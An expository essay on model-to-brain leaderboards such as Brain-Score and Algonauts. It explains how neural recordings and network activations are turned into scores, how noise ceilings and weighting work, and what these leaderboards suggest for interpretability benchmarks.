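# Brain-Score, Algonauts and the case for interpretability leaderboards

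## What a model-to-brain leaderboard is and where it came from

A model-to-brain leaderboard is a public table that ranks artificial neural networks by how well they predict recordings from brains. One such leaderboard, Brain-Score, began with recordings from two macaque monkeys. Experimenters showed the monkeys 2,560 grey pictures of objects such as boats, chairs and faces, each for a tenth of a second, and measured how strongly 256 neurons in the visual part of the brain responded. In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) ran the same pictures through networks built to label photographs. For each neuron, they found a weighted sum of a network's internal values that matched the neuron's responses to some of the pictures, then tested it on the rest. They ranked the networks by averaging how well these sums predicted the neurons' responses with how closely the networks' mistakes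 matched human mistakes on a similar task. DenseNet-169, whose designers had not been trying to imitate a brain, came first of the 25 networks in their table.

### Networks, visual areas and recordings

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number, often after turning negative totals into zero. Engineers arrange the units in layers. The first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, every later layer works on the output of earlier ones, and the last layer scores each possible label, such as "boat" or "chair". To train the network, engineers show it labelled pictures and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the right label scores higher. The values the units compute for a picture are called activations. Nobody decides in advance what the middle layers should compute,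 so it was surprising that their activations resemble brain activity at all.

The visual areas in question form a chain called the ventral stream, which supports object recognition in monkeys and people. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, describe it as a series of stages. Neurons in the first area, V1, respond to edges and so pick out rough outlines. In the last area, inferior temporal cortex (IT), the joint activity of the neurons is enough to identify an object even when it has moved, turned or changed size. V4, which lies between them, supplies most of IT's input from the rest of the cortex.

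To record from these areas in a monkey, surgeons implant arrays of fine electrodes that detect spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby neurons. The recordings are precise to the millisecond and nearly to the single cell, but an array samples only a few hundred sites in areas that contain many millions of neurons. Responses to the same picture also vary from one showing to the next, so the Brain-Score experimenters showed each picture about 50 times and averaged the responses.

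Human volunteers rarely have electrodes in their brains, so most human data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity. fMRI covers the whole brain at a resolution of millimetres. But one cubic millimetre of cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons, and blood flow takes seconds to react, so each measurement is roughly an average over many neurons and several seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields around active neurons, captures timing to the millisecond but loses most of the detail about location.

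### Object recognition and IT

Before 2014, neuroscientists had good models of V1 and rather poor ones of V4 and IT. To find better ones, Yamins and colleagues generated thousands of small networks that differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the patch of the image each unit covers. For each network, they measured how well a simple classifier could use the network's output to name the object in a picture, and how well a weighted sum of that output predicted the responses of 168 IT neurons.

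Networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at predicting IT. The correlation was 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings. It was 0.78 among about 2,000 others, whose settings a search procedure had tuned for object recognition without using neural data. The best recognisers in this second group predicted IT about as well as networks tuned directly to predict it.

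Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network that matched people's performance on the same recognition task. Its top layer accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variation in IT responses, which is the variation left after correcting for noise between repeated showings. That was roughly double the best earlier models. The layer just below the top accounted for 51.7% in V4. They fitted only the final weighted sum to brain data.

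To check whether the network predicted IT neurons only because it could tell categories apart, such as faces and chairs, the researchers tested an imaginary observer with perfect access to the category labels. The labels alone predicted IT better than chance but clearly worse than the network did, and they predicted almost nothing in V4, so the network's match to the neurons went beyond categories. But the network left about half of the explainable variation unexplained, the recordings came from two animals, and a correlation across networks does not show which property of the good ones is responsible.

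### Why laboratories could not compare their models

Other groups soon had networks that predicted visual responses, but neuroscientists were poorly equipped to tell which came closest to the brain. James DiCarlo, the MIT neuroscientist whose laboratory produced both the 2014 result and Brain-Score, told Petersen (*Scoring the Brain*, 2021) that without standard data and standard models, it is very hard to know whether the field is making progress.

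Some of the trouble starts before any model is involved. An electrode outside the cells picks up signals from several of them at once, and software has to sort the spikes by cell. Different sorting programs give different results, especially when the spikes are small relative to the background noise. Jeremy Magland, who led a project to test such programs, told Petersen that the situation was "sort of the wild west", with each laboratory following a workflow that did not transfer to other laboratories.

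Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, describe what a modeller had to do to show that a new model beat the old ones. The modeller had to work out which measurements mattered, get them from whoever held them, and understand each experiment well enough to repeat it on a model in the same way rivals had. If one group reported a correlation of 0.6 for its model on pictures of faces, and another reported 0.4 on outdoor scenes using a different measure of similarity, the two scores wouldn't show which model was better. Most modellers sensibly chose a narrower problem they could solve alone, which produced separate models for edges, textures, curves and faces. Schrimpf and colleagues call this "divide and conquer later". They also concede that part of the field thought it was too early to do anything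 else, because the building blocks were not yet understood well enough to assemble.

### What ImageNet had done for computer vision

Computer vision had already been through this, and the result was a contest. In the ImageNet challenge, which ran every year from 2010, the organisers published a large set of labelled photographs for training and a second set with the labels withheld. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how entrants sent their guesses for the second set to a server that scored them, and how the most successful explained their methods at a workshop afterwards. The format came from PASCAL VOC, an older contest with 20 kinds of object and about 20,000 images. ImageNet had 1,000 kinds and well over a million images, and more than fifty institutions took part.

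The usual measure of error was the share of test pictures whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning entry's error as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won, and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. It is hard to say how much of this improvement the contest itself caused, because computing was getting cheaper in the same years and the million labelled pictures would have been useful without any ranking. But the ranking plainly settled arguments, because every entry faced the same hidden labels and nobody could attribute AlexNet's lead to an easier test.

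Brain-Score applied this arrangement to neuroscience in 2018, using neural responses in place of ImageNet's labels. The platform holds the recordings and the scoring code, and a modeller who submits a network gets back a score and a rank. A year later, *The Algonauts Project* (Cichy, Roig and colleagues, 2019) announced a time-limited contest with a workshop. It used fMRI and MEG recordings from people and held back the brain responses to the test pictures. An earlier website, the Neural Prediction Challenge, had offered something similar to both on a smaller scale.

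The common test soon complicated the story from 2014. Among networks that labelled fewer than 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly on the first guess, Schrimpf and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy and the overall brain score. Above 70%, they found no significant correlation, and the most accurate network they tested, at 82.9%, came thirteenth. However, all the networks above 70% scored between 0.52 and 0.55, and a trend is hard to detect in so narrow a range. Still, better object recognition was no longer a reliable way to get a more brain-like network, which researchers could see only by comparing many networks on one scale.

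A program that labels photographs correctly has done the job people wanted done, whereas a network that predicts neural responses has supplied evidence about whether it works the way the brain does. Cichy and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect predictor would not by itself be an explanation. They argue that a good explanation must at least predict, and that a ranking shows researchers which models are worth the effort of explaining. This is reasonable as long as the models that score well also tend to be good models of the brain.

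### Goodhart's law

A score may stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people start working to raise it. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone uses it for control. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about university audits, gave the idea the wording now known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, we can learn a good deal about students from exam results, but less once teachers start teaching to the exam.

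On a leaderboard, the first entries would be networks that people had built for other reasons, and among those a high score may well indicate a real likeness to the brain. Modellers would then begin to keep whatever changes raised the score. Some changes would make the network more brain-like and others would merely suit the particular pictures, neurons or scoring method, but a higher score would not show which kind had produced it. Schrimpf and colleagues raised this worry about their own platform in 2020 and proposed, among other things, limiting how often a modeller could see test scores and continuing to add new experiments. Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb, and how fast a measure becomes unreliable depends on how many ways there are to raise it without getting nearer to the goal.

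### Why interpretability researchers look to neuroscience

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained network. Engineers can read every weight and activation in a network they build, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they mean. People want to know how a system reaches its outputs so they can judge whether it is reliable or fair. Some researchers study single units. Others look for "features", patterns of activation across many units that stand for one thing, or for circuits, subsets of the network's parts that together carry out one behaviour.

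In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find the same traps in neuroscience and interpretability. One is to assume that a system uses any information researchers can read out of it. Experimenters can tell from activity across much of a person's visual system what category of object the person is looking at, but only some of those areas predict how the person will classify it. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. Another trap is to judge what a component did by how much its removal disrupts the system. If experimenters briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song deteriorates at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. Networks also compensate when researchers remove a component. One of the co-authors, N. Apurva Ratan Murty, also co-wrote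 the 2020 article on Brain-Score. Hu and colleagues ask for stricter reasoning from evidence to mechanism, so that findings build on one another, but they do not propose a ranking.

Interpretability researchers can share the object they study more easily than neuroscientists can. Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, points out in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses it, because the probe has to come out or the animal dies, and that colleagues elsewhere can never examine that same cell. Anyone can load the same copy of an artificial network, and Olah's collaborators all know unit 447 in one layer of the vision network InceptionV1 as the car detector. Neuroscientists have had to work to share even recordings of neurons. The journal eLife's editors, in their assessment of *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen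 Brain Observatory*, judged that shared recordings had already advanced research, and the article lists barriers that remain.

Interpretability researchers have lacked an agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Olah and colleagues acknowledged this in a 2020 article, quoted in the Dynamically Typed newsletter's *Distill: Zoom in on Circuits*, and noted that researchers with a deep-learning background tended to want an "interpretability benchmark". *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) recommends developing such benchmarks from neuroscience and cognitive science. The review *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) described the field as having only recently begun to standardise how it evaluates its methods.

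One weakness of the analogy is that, for most networks, nobody has a list of correct explanations to score against. ImageNet has labels written by people, and Brain-Score has recordings from monkeys' neurons. An interpretability leaderboard would have to rank methods by a proxy for correctness, much as Brain-Score ranks networks by a proxy for likeness to the brain. Public rankings might help interpretability researchers build on one another's findings, or they might lead researchers to produce explanations that score well but are wrong.

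## How recordings and network activations become one number

Scoring a network against a brain area requires recordings, a way to predict responses from the network's activations, and an estimate of how much of the recordings is noise. Brain-Score's designers had several reasonable options for each, and different options give different scores. Their original benchmark for V4 and IT shows how the three fit together.

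### The recordings

The data come from *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, in which Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) asked whether activity in a monkey's visual areas could account for which objects people find easy or hard to recognise. Weighted sums of firing rates in inferior temporal (IT) cortex could, while activity in V4 did very poorly. The experiment wasn't about ranking networks, but it required recording responses to thousands of difficult pictures, which Brain-Score also needed.

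The researchers began with three-dimensional computer models of 64 objects, eight from each of eight categories. Software drew each object at some position, size and angle and pasted it onto a randomly chosen natural scene, so the background usually gave no clue to the object. They made 5,760 grey pictures this way. In 640 of them, the objects appear in a standard view, such as a car from the side. Another 2,560 have medium variation, with objects turned by up to 45 degrees about each axis. The other 2,560 have high variation, with turns of up to 90 degrees and larger shifts in position and size.

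Some papers that use these data give 2,560 pictures and others give 3,200. Brain-Score's early papers give 2,560, the size of the medium or high set alone. The larger figure is probably the standard views and the medium set combined, which total 3,200.

Each of the two monkeys had three electrode arrays in the left half of its brain, one in V4 and two in IT. Of the 576 electrodes, Majaj and colleagues kept the 296 (128 in V4 and 168 in IT) that responded most strongly to a separate set of pictures. Brain-Score uses 88 of those V4 electrodes and all 168 in IT. Its papers call these recording sites neurons, but most of the electrodes picked up the combined activity of several cells.

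The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot, for which they got juice. Pictures flashed at the centre of their gaze, separated by 100 milliseconds of blank screen. Each picture appeared at least 28 times, and usually about 50, in random order. For each showing, the researchers counted the spikes at each recording site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared, when the responses contain most of the information about the object's category. They subtracted the site's response to a blank screen, corrected for differences between days, and averaged over the repeats.

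This leaves a table with one row per picture, one column per site and one number in each cell. The table no longer contains the timing of spikes within the window or the differences between showings of the same picture.

The repeats took weeks, and over that time an electrode may start recording different cells. To see whether this mattered, Majaj and colleagues compared averages of six showings from the same day with averages of six showings from different days. The two sets of averages gave similar predictions of how hard each recognition test would be, with a correlation of 0.91 for IT and 0.92 for V4. So this drift had little effect on their analysis, which pooled many sites. It could matter more for Brain-Score, which predicts each site separately.

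### Choosing a layer

A network shown the same pictures produces a similar table for each layer, with one column per unit. Some networks have hundreds of layers, while the ventral stream has only a handful of areas, and DenseNet-169's design doesn't determine which layer should correspond to IT. Schrimpf and colleagues picked candidate layers by hand at several depths, scored each one against both areas, and reported the best score for each area. DenseNet-169's best layer for IT was in its last main block.

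Picking the layer with the highest score inflates that score a little. Each measurement contains some error, so the highest of twenty layers' scores will tend to be one that the error raised. The effect is probably small here, because each score summarises predictions for dozens of sites and thousands of pictures, but it gives networks with many candidate layers a slight advantage.

Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, avoided most of this search with CORnet-S, a network they built with four parts that stand for V1, V2, V4 and IT. They argue that a model of the brain should ideally come with such an assignment and leave nothing to tune afterwards. (They did still report the best time step, since CORnet-S passes its activity through the same part more than once.)

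### Shrinking the activations

DenseNet-169's best IT layer computes about 56,000 values for each picture. With that many values and only a few thousand pictures, a weighted sum could match almost any set of responses exactly, including random ones, but would then fail to predict responses to new pictures.

Schrimpf and colleagues therefore shrank each layer in advance with principal components analysis (PCA), which replaces a large set of values with a smaller set of weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation as possible. They ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through the network, found the 1,000 sums that varied most, and used those same sums for the pictures shown to the monkeys. A thousand photographs can differ in at most 999 independent ways, so these sums keep practically all the variation among the photographs. They may lose differences that appear only among the monkeys' pictures,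 which look unlike ImageNet.

### Fitting and testing the weighted sum

For each recording site, the model of the response is

y = Xw + ε

Here y is the list of the site's averaged responses, one per picture. X is the table of network values, with a row for each picture and 1,000 columns. The list w, which we have to find, holds a weight for each column, and ε is the part of the responses that the weighted sum doesn't account for.

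Schrimpf and colleagues found ordinary linear regression slow and not robust enough, so they followed Yamins and colleagues in using partial least squares (PLS) with 25 components. For a single site, PLS first finds the weighted sum of the 1,000 columns that has the largest covariance with the site's responses, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. It subtracts from the columns everything this sum accounts for, finds the best sum in what remains, and repeats until it has 25 sums. It then predicts the site's responses from those sums. Since every step is linear, the final prediction still uses one weight per column.

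PCA and PLS both reduce many values to a few, but PCA uses only the network's activations, while PLS also uses the neural recordings. Suppose a layer's activations vary a lot with background texture and only slightly with whether there is a face. PCA would put texture first. For a recording site that responds more strongly to faces, PLS would probably pick up the face signal early. The fit misses real structure if it uses too few components and starts to fit noise if it uses too many.

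To test the fit, Kubilius and colleagues divided the 2,560 pictures into ten parts with the same mix of objects in each. They fitted the weights on nine parts, or 2,304 pictures, predicted the responses to the other 256, and repeated this until they had tested every part. Each object appears in 40 pictures, and 36 of them are in the fitting set every time. The test therefore measures how well the weights predict responses to new pictures of the same objects in the same style.

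The score for a site is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual responses to the test pictures:

r = Σ(y − ȳ)(y′ − ȳ′) / √[Σ(y − ȳ)² × Σ(y′ − ȳ′)²]

where y′ is the prediction and a bar marks an average over pictures. It is 1 if predictions and responses rise and fall exactly in step, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Predictions that are all twice too large still get full marks.

For each division of the pictures, Schrimpf and colleagues took the median of r over the sites in an area, because the responses were far from normally distributed. They then averaged these medians over the divisions to get the network's linear predictivity for that area. DenseNet-169 scored 0.663 for V4 and 0.606 for IT. A median depends only on the middle of the ranked values, so a network could do much worse on a minority of sites, such as those that respond mainly to faces, and keep the same score.

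### How high a score could go

An IT score of 0.606 falls short of a perfect score partly because the recordings are noisy. Suppose a site's response is the sum of a signal, which depends only on the picture, and noise, which varies each time the picture is shown. Let S be the variance of the signal across pictures and N the variance of the noise in a single showing. Averaging n showings doesn't change the signal but divides the noise variance by n, so the averaged responses have a variance of S + N/n.

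A model that sees only the picture can't predict the noise, so the best possible prediction is the signal itself. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026), a step-by-step derivation by a former graduate student in a monkey-vision laboratory, proves that no other prediction does better. The noise is independent of the signal, so the covariance between the signal and the averaged response is just S. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

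highest possible r = S / (√S × √(S + N/n)) = √[S / (S + N/n)]

This is the noise ceiling for a correlation. The fraction inside the root is the reliability, which is the share of the variance that comes from the signal and the most that any model could explain.

For example, if a site has a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 36, one showing per picture gives a reliability of 4/40 = 0.1 and a ceiling of √0.1, so even a perfect model would score only about 0.32. Averaging over 36 showings reduces the noise variance to 1, which raises the reliability to 4/5 = 0.8 and the ceiling to about 0.89. In *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, Pospisil and Bair (2021) point out that researchers have proposed many corrections for this effect but haven't agreed on which is least biased.

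Researchers never observe the signal directly, so they have to estimate the reliability from the repeats. A common way is to split the 36 showings at random into two halves and average each. In our example each half-average has a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 36/18 = 2. The halves share only the signal, so they correlate at 4/6, or 0.67. That is the reliability of 18 showings, and we want it for 36. Charles Spearman and William Brown worked out the conversion in 1910, for psychological tests of different lengths:

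full reliability = 2 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.8

Taking the square root gives a ceiling of 0.89, as before. In practice researchers repeat this for many random splits and average the results.

### The missing square root

The 0.8 in the example is the largest share of the variance that a perfect model could explain. The highest correlation a model could reach is its square root, about 0.89. Researchers may mistake the 0.8 itself for that limit because it came from correlating two halves of the data. This mistake sets the ceiling too low and makes models look closer to it than they are. Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart warn against it in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (2025), and conclude from a systematic review of the literature that this mistaken reading is the most common one. People often learn the method informally, which may contribute to the mistake. The former student who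 wrote the derivation above describes the method as "almost like a piece of lab folklore".

The 2018 Brain-Score results seem to use a ceiling that is too low. Schrimpf and colleagues give a ceiling of 0.817 for IT and compare DenseNet-169's score of 0.606 with it directly. By that comparison, the model reaches 74% of the ceiling, or 55% of the explainable variance once both correlations are squared. But they describe the ceiling as a split-half correlation with the Spearman-Brown correction and don't mention taking its square root. If they didn't take one, the highest possible correlation is √0.817, or about 0.90, and DenseNet-169 is further from the ceiling than their comparison suggests.

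| Meaning of the 0.817 ceiling | Share of the highest correlation | Share of the explainable variance |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible correlation | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Highest possible explained variance | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The second row is more likely to be right, given how they describe the calculation.

The problem appears to remain in the platform's software. Brain-Score's code repository includes a worked example on the public IT data, with a raw correlation of 0.2255, a ceiling of 0.8158 and a final score of 0.0764, which is the square of 0.2255/0.8158. If the 0.8158 is again a reliability, the score should have been 0.2255²/0.8158, or 0.0623. In that case, the example's formula would give a perfect model a score of about 1.23, although Brain-Score's *Benchmarks* documentation page defines 1 as matching the data to ceiling level.

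This mistake does not affect the ranking on a single benchmark, because it raises every network's score by the same factor. But it changes how much of the brain's response seems left to explain, and the error is larger when the data are noisier. If the reliability is 0.5, for instance, the mistake doubles the apparent share of explainable variance. Because the size of the error depends on the noise, it can also distort an average over several benchmarks.

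### When the ceiling estimate itself is too low

A researcher can take the square root correctly and still get the ceiling wrong. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically how five common estimators behave and tested them on simulated recordings, where they knew the true ceiling. Martin Schrimpf, first author of the Brain-Score papers, is a co-author.

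The main assumption is that a site responds to a picture the same way every time, apart from noise. If it does, the split-half method works well as long as the repeats are about equally noisy. Maier and colleagues prefer another method that also works, which is to measure how much responses to the same picture vary between showings and subtract that noise from the total variance.

But an animal may be less alert one day than the next, and a picture it has seen forty times may affect it differently from a new one. Both methods then set the ceiling too low, because they treat some of the real change in response as noise. The error shrinks in proportion to the number of repeats, so it is probably small for the Majaj data, which has around 50 showings per picture.

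The problem is worse when each "repeat" is a different person, as in many studies where volunteers watch a film or hear a story once. Researchers often estimate the ceiling by measuring how well the average response of the other volunteers predicts each volunteer's response. If the same spot in the brain scan responds to faces in one viewer and to voices in another, the group average predicts neither viewer well, even if both respond very reliably. Adding more viewers doesn't fix this. An encoding model with weights fitted separately for each viewer could then beat the estimated ceiling.

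Some researchers include the volunteer's own data in the average and treat the result as an upper limit. In the simulations of different people, this supposed limit fell below the true ceiling once there were about eight people. A method that Schrimpf introduced in 2021 fits a linear model to predict one volunteer's recordings from the others', and extrapolates to an infinite number of volunteers. In principle, its estimate could reach the true ceiling, but with recordings of realistic length it was also too low. Maier and colleagues suggest that this may be why models so often score above ceilings estimated this way.

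They also ran the estimators on two fMRI datasets and one set of scalp recordings (EEG). The estimates changed with the number of repeats much as the mathematics predicted, although nobody knows the true ceilings for real brains. They did not try the estimators on recordings from electrodes inside the brain, like those in the Majaj data.

When only a lower limit on the ceiling is known, they recommend giving the score as a range, from the raw score to the raw score divided by that limit. For DenseNet-169 on IT, with a limit of 0.90, the correlation would range from 0.61 to 0.67, which is narrow because the recordings are good. With a limit of 0.3 and a raw score of 0.2, the range would be 0.2 to 0.67, and we would know very little about how good the model was.

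Most of these errors inflate the model's score. However, noise shared by several repeats, such as a slow drift in the equipment, lowers the score because the estimators count it as signal.

The ceiling of 0.817 measures how consistent each recording site's responses are across repeats. Schrimpf and colleagues concede that it may be unreasonable to expect one model to predict the quirks of every monkey, and that a fairer ceiling might reflect what monkeys have in common. With only two animals, they could not estimate that ceiling. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues for comparing models with the similarity between one brain and another, which is typically lower than the ceiling from repeats in the same subject. A network that explains 45% of the explainable variance in one monkey's IT could therefore be closer to matching a second monkey than it sounds, because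 the second monkey would probably not reach 100% either.

### Scoring behaviour

Brain-Score also compares networks' mistakes with people's. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) collected the data online for *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior…*, which compares people, monkeys and deep networks. They showed 1,472 people pictures of 24 kinds of object, in the same style as the pictures shown to the monkeys. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the person then chose between the right object and a wrong one. Brain-Score uses the 240 pictures with the most answers, about 60 answers for each pairing of a picture with a wrong option.

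The network has to make the same choices, but it wasn't trained on these 24 objects. So Schrimpf and colleagues use 2,160 other pictures to train a simple classifier on the activations just before the network's final layer. For each of the 240 test pictures, the classifier gives a probability for every object. If the picture shows a dog and the wrong option is a bear, the network's chance of choosing correctly is p(dog) / (p(dog) + p(bear)).

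A high chance of choosing "dog" is less impressive if the network tends to choose "dog" for everything. The researchers correct for this with a standard measure from psychology called d′, which compares how often someone chooses "dog" when there is a dog with how often they choose it when there isn't:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With 90% hits and 20% false alarms, d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. Dogs may generally be harder to tell from bears than from zebras, so the researchers subtract the average for each pair of objects. This leaves a number for how much harder or easier each picture is than other pictures with the same two options. The behavioural score is the correlation between the network's numbers and people's.

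A network that never made a mistake would not get a perfect score, because people find some pictures harder than others and the network wouldn't. PNASNet, the most accurate network in the 2018 comparison, did clearly better than people on about 4% of the 5,520 pairings of a picture with a wrong option, which lowered its score. People did clearly better than PNASNet on about 35%, so its main problem was still ordinary mistakes.

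The behavioural score separated the 25 networks much more than the neural scores did. AlexNet's IT score of 0.589 was close to DenseNet-169's 0.606, but its behavioural score was 0.245, compared with 0.378 for DenseNet-169. Across all the networks, IT scores ranged from 0.542 to 0.606 and behavioural scores from 0.180 to 0.389.

Schrimpf and colleagues estimated the ceiling for behaviour, 0.497, by comparing two halves of the human answers. Their formula for the score already divides by the square root of the agreement between halves, but they also compare the best scores with the ceiling. Doing both would correct for noise twice, so the published scores are presumably uncorrected.

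### Comparing similarities instead of fitting weights

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with a brain area without fitting any weights between them. For every pair of pictures, the researcher measures how different the area's responses are, for example as 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity across sites. The researcher does the same with the network's activations and checks whether the two sets of differences agree.

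Suppose we have pictures of two faces and a chair. In IT, the difference between the faces is 0.2, and the chair differs from them by 0.9 and 0.8. In the network, the same differences are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. These two lists correlate at 0.95, so the network groups the pictures much as IT does. The 2,560 pictures in the Majaj data would give lists of about 3.3 million differences, one for each pair of pictures.

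RSA doesn't require matching units to neurons, so it can compare very different kinds of data. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used it to compare 37 models with fMRI from human IT and cell recordings from monkey IT, all for the same pictures. The models that recognised objects better were also more like IT, in that they grouped pictures more strongly by category.

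Linear predictivity and RSA can disagree about the same network because they ignore different things. In a layer where 990 units respond to background texture and ten behave just like IT neurons, linear predictivity could be very high, because the fit can give the ten units large weights and the rest almost none. RSA would give the same layer a low score, because the texture units dominate the differences between its responses to different pictures. Whether the layer is like IT depends on whether we care that it contains the right information or that this information makes up most of what it represents.

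RSA in turn doesn't account for which neuron gives which response. If we shuffled the sets of responses among the recording sites, the differences between pictures would stay the same. More generally, two populations can have the same pattern of similarities even if no neuron in one behaves like any neuron in the other. Schrimpf and colleagues therefore preferred linear predictivity, which predicts the firing rate at each site.

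Researchers can also combine linear fitting with RSA. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) reweighted each network's features to fit the brain data, then ran RSA on pictures and people not used in the fit. Reweighting improved the match with human IT by 124%. The networks had many of the right features but in the wrong proportions, which lowers the score in ordinary RSA but mostly doesn't affect linear predictivity.

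Neuroscience doesn't determine which method to use, or many of the smaller choices, such as the time window, the number of PLS components, and the use of a median. A Stanford lecture on BBScore (2026), a tool for comparing models with brain data, lists 21 metrics to choose from, including PLS and RSA. Even the choice of neurons is partly open. When Kubilius and colleagues checked CORnet-S and other networks on fresh recordings of 288 neurons, the data were very noisy, probably because the electrodes were wearing out, so they kept only the 86 most consistent neurons. Selecting neurons this way is sensible, but the score then describes the neurons that are easiest to measure.

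## How Brain-Score turns many tests into one ranking

Brain-Score's developers built most of the choices about layers, fitting and noise into software so that it tests every network the same way. The website shows each network's score on each benchmark, its average for each brain area and an overall score that determines its rank.

### What modellers must commit to

In 2020 Schrimpf and colleagues set three requirements for a model. It must take the same input as the eye, which in practice means the pixels of a picture or film. It must consist of parts that resemble networks of neurons, and the modeller must say which parts correspond to which brain areas. It must also be able to attempt the tasks that experimenters give people and monkeys.

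The pixel requirement rules out models that start from a description of the picture, such as the angle of a line. Such models would need new descriptions for each experiment, whereas pixels work for almost any experiment on vision. Assigning layers to brain areas makes a model easier to prove wrong. If a modeller has said layer 12 is IT and it predicts IT badly, they can't switch to layer 15 afterwards.

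Most networks from computer vision lack these commitments, so the developers provide code that adds them. For instance, the modeller states how much of the visual field the network's input covers. If 224 pixels stand for 8 degrees, a picture that spanned 4 degrees for the monkey should take up 112 pixels. The code also turns activations into predicted firing rates, and label probabilities into choices such as "dog" or "bear". The same benchmark can then run on any network, much as an experimenter can repeat one experiment on several animals.

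The requirements exclude some good science. A neuroscientist with an equation for how V1 neurons respond to edges can't submit it without building it into a model that also recognises objects. Schrimpf and colleagues accept this because they want models of visual object recognition as a whole.

### Benchmarks and private data

A benchmark consists of experimental data, code that repeats the experiment on a model, and a rule for comparing the results. The IT benchmark, for example, includes the recordings, the time window for counting spikes, and the 25-component fit. Two benchmarks can apply different rules to the same recordings. The developers usually keep the analysis choices of the scientists who ran the experiment, and they accept any benchmark that is even distantly relevant. They acknowledge that the people willing to add tests will therefore shape what the platform measures.

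Laboratories can contribute data for Brain-Score to test models on without making it available to download. According to Brain-Score's installation guide, users can run only a limited set of public benchmarks on their own computers and must submit a model through the website to get the rest of its scores.

Private data also reduce the inflation that comes from picking the best of many layers. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (Berrios and Deza, 2022) describes trying every layer of a network on the public benchmarks, settling on the best ones, and only then submitting the network for private scoring. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) used the same data to choose layers and to score them, so it also checked the results on a private part of each dataset. This guards well against layers that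 scored well by chance on particular pictures, but less well against a network that suits one style of picture, because the private part comes from the same experiment.

### How much each test counts

Schrimpf and colleagues considered weighting some benchmarks more heavily than others, but any particular set of weights seemed arbitrary to them, so they weighted all scores equally. In 2018 the overall score was the plain average of V4, IT and behaviour. The top three networks were:

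| Network | V4 | IT | Behaviour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0.549 |
| CORnet-S | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.382 | 0.544 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.653 | 0.585 | 0.389 | 0.542 |

DenseNet-169 beats ResNet-101 on both brain areas and loses on behaviour, so the order of the two depends on how much behaviour counts. Suppose behaviour gets a share w of the weight, and V4 and IT split the rest equally. DenseNet-169 averages 0.6345 on the two areas and ResNet-101 averages 0.619, so DenseNet-169's lead is

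0.0155 × (1 − w) − 0.011 × w

This falls to zero when w = 0.0155/0.0265, or about 0.585, so ResNet-101 wins if behaviour counts for 59% or more. Someone who cares mainly about whether a model makes human-like mistakes could defend such a weight, though it is well above the one-third weight that behaviour had in 2018.

Equal weights also don't give the tests equal influence. The 25 networks scored in 2018 differ over three times as much on behaviour as on either brain area, so behaviour accounts for most of the difference in their average scores. Schrimpf and colleagues noted that year that their average might penalise scores with low variance. If we instead rescale each test's scores so that the worst network gets 0 and the best gets 1, DenseNet-169 stays first, but ResNet-101 drops from third to around seventh.

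The weights have changed since then. In the platform's 2022 competition, the overall score was the average of five scores, for V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour, so behaviour had a fifth of the weight. By 2024 it was the average of one neural score and one behavioural score, so behaviour had half. Grouping benchmarks helps limit the weight of any one experiment. In a flat average, turning one experiment into ten benchmarks would give it ten times the weight.

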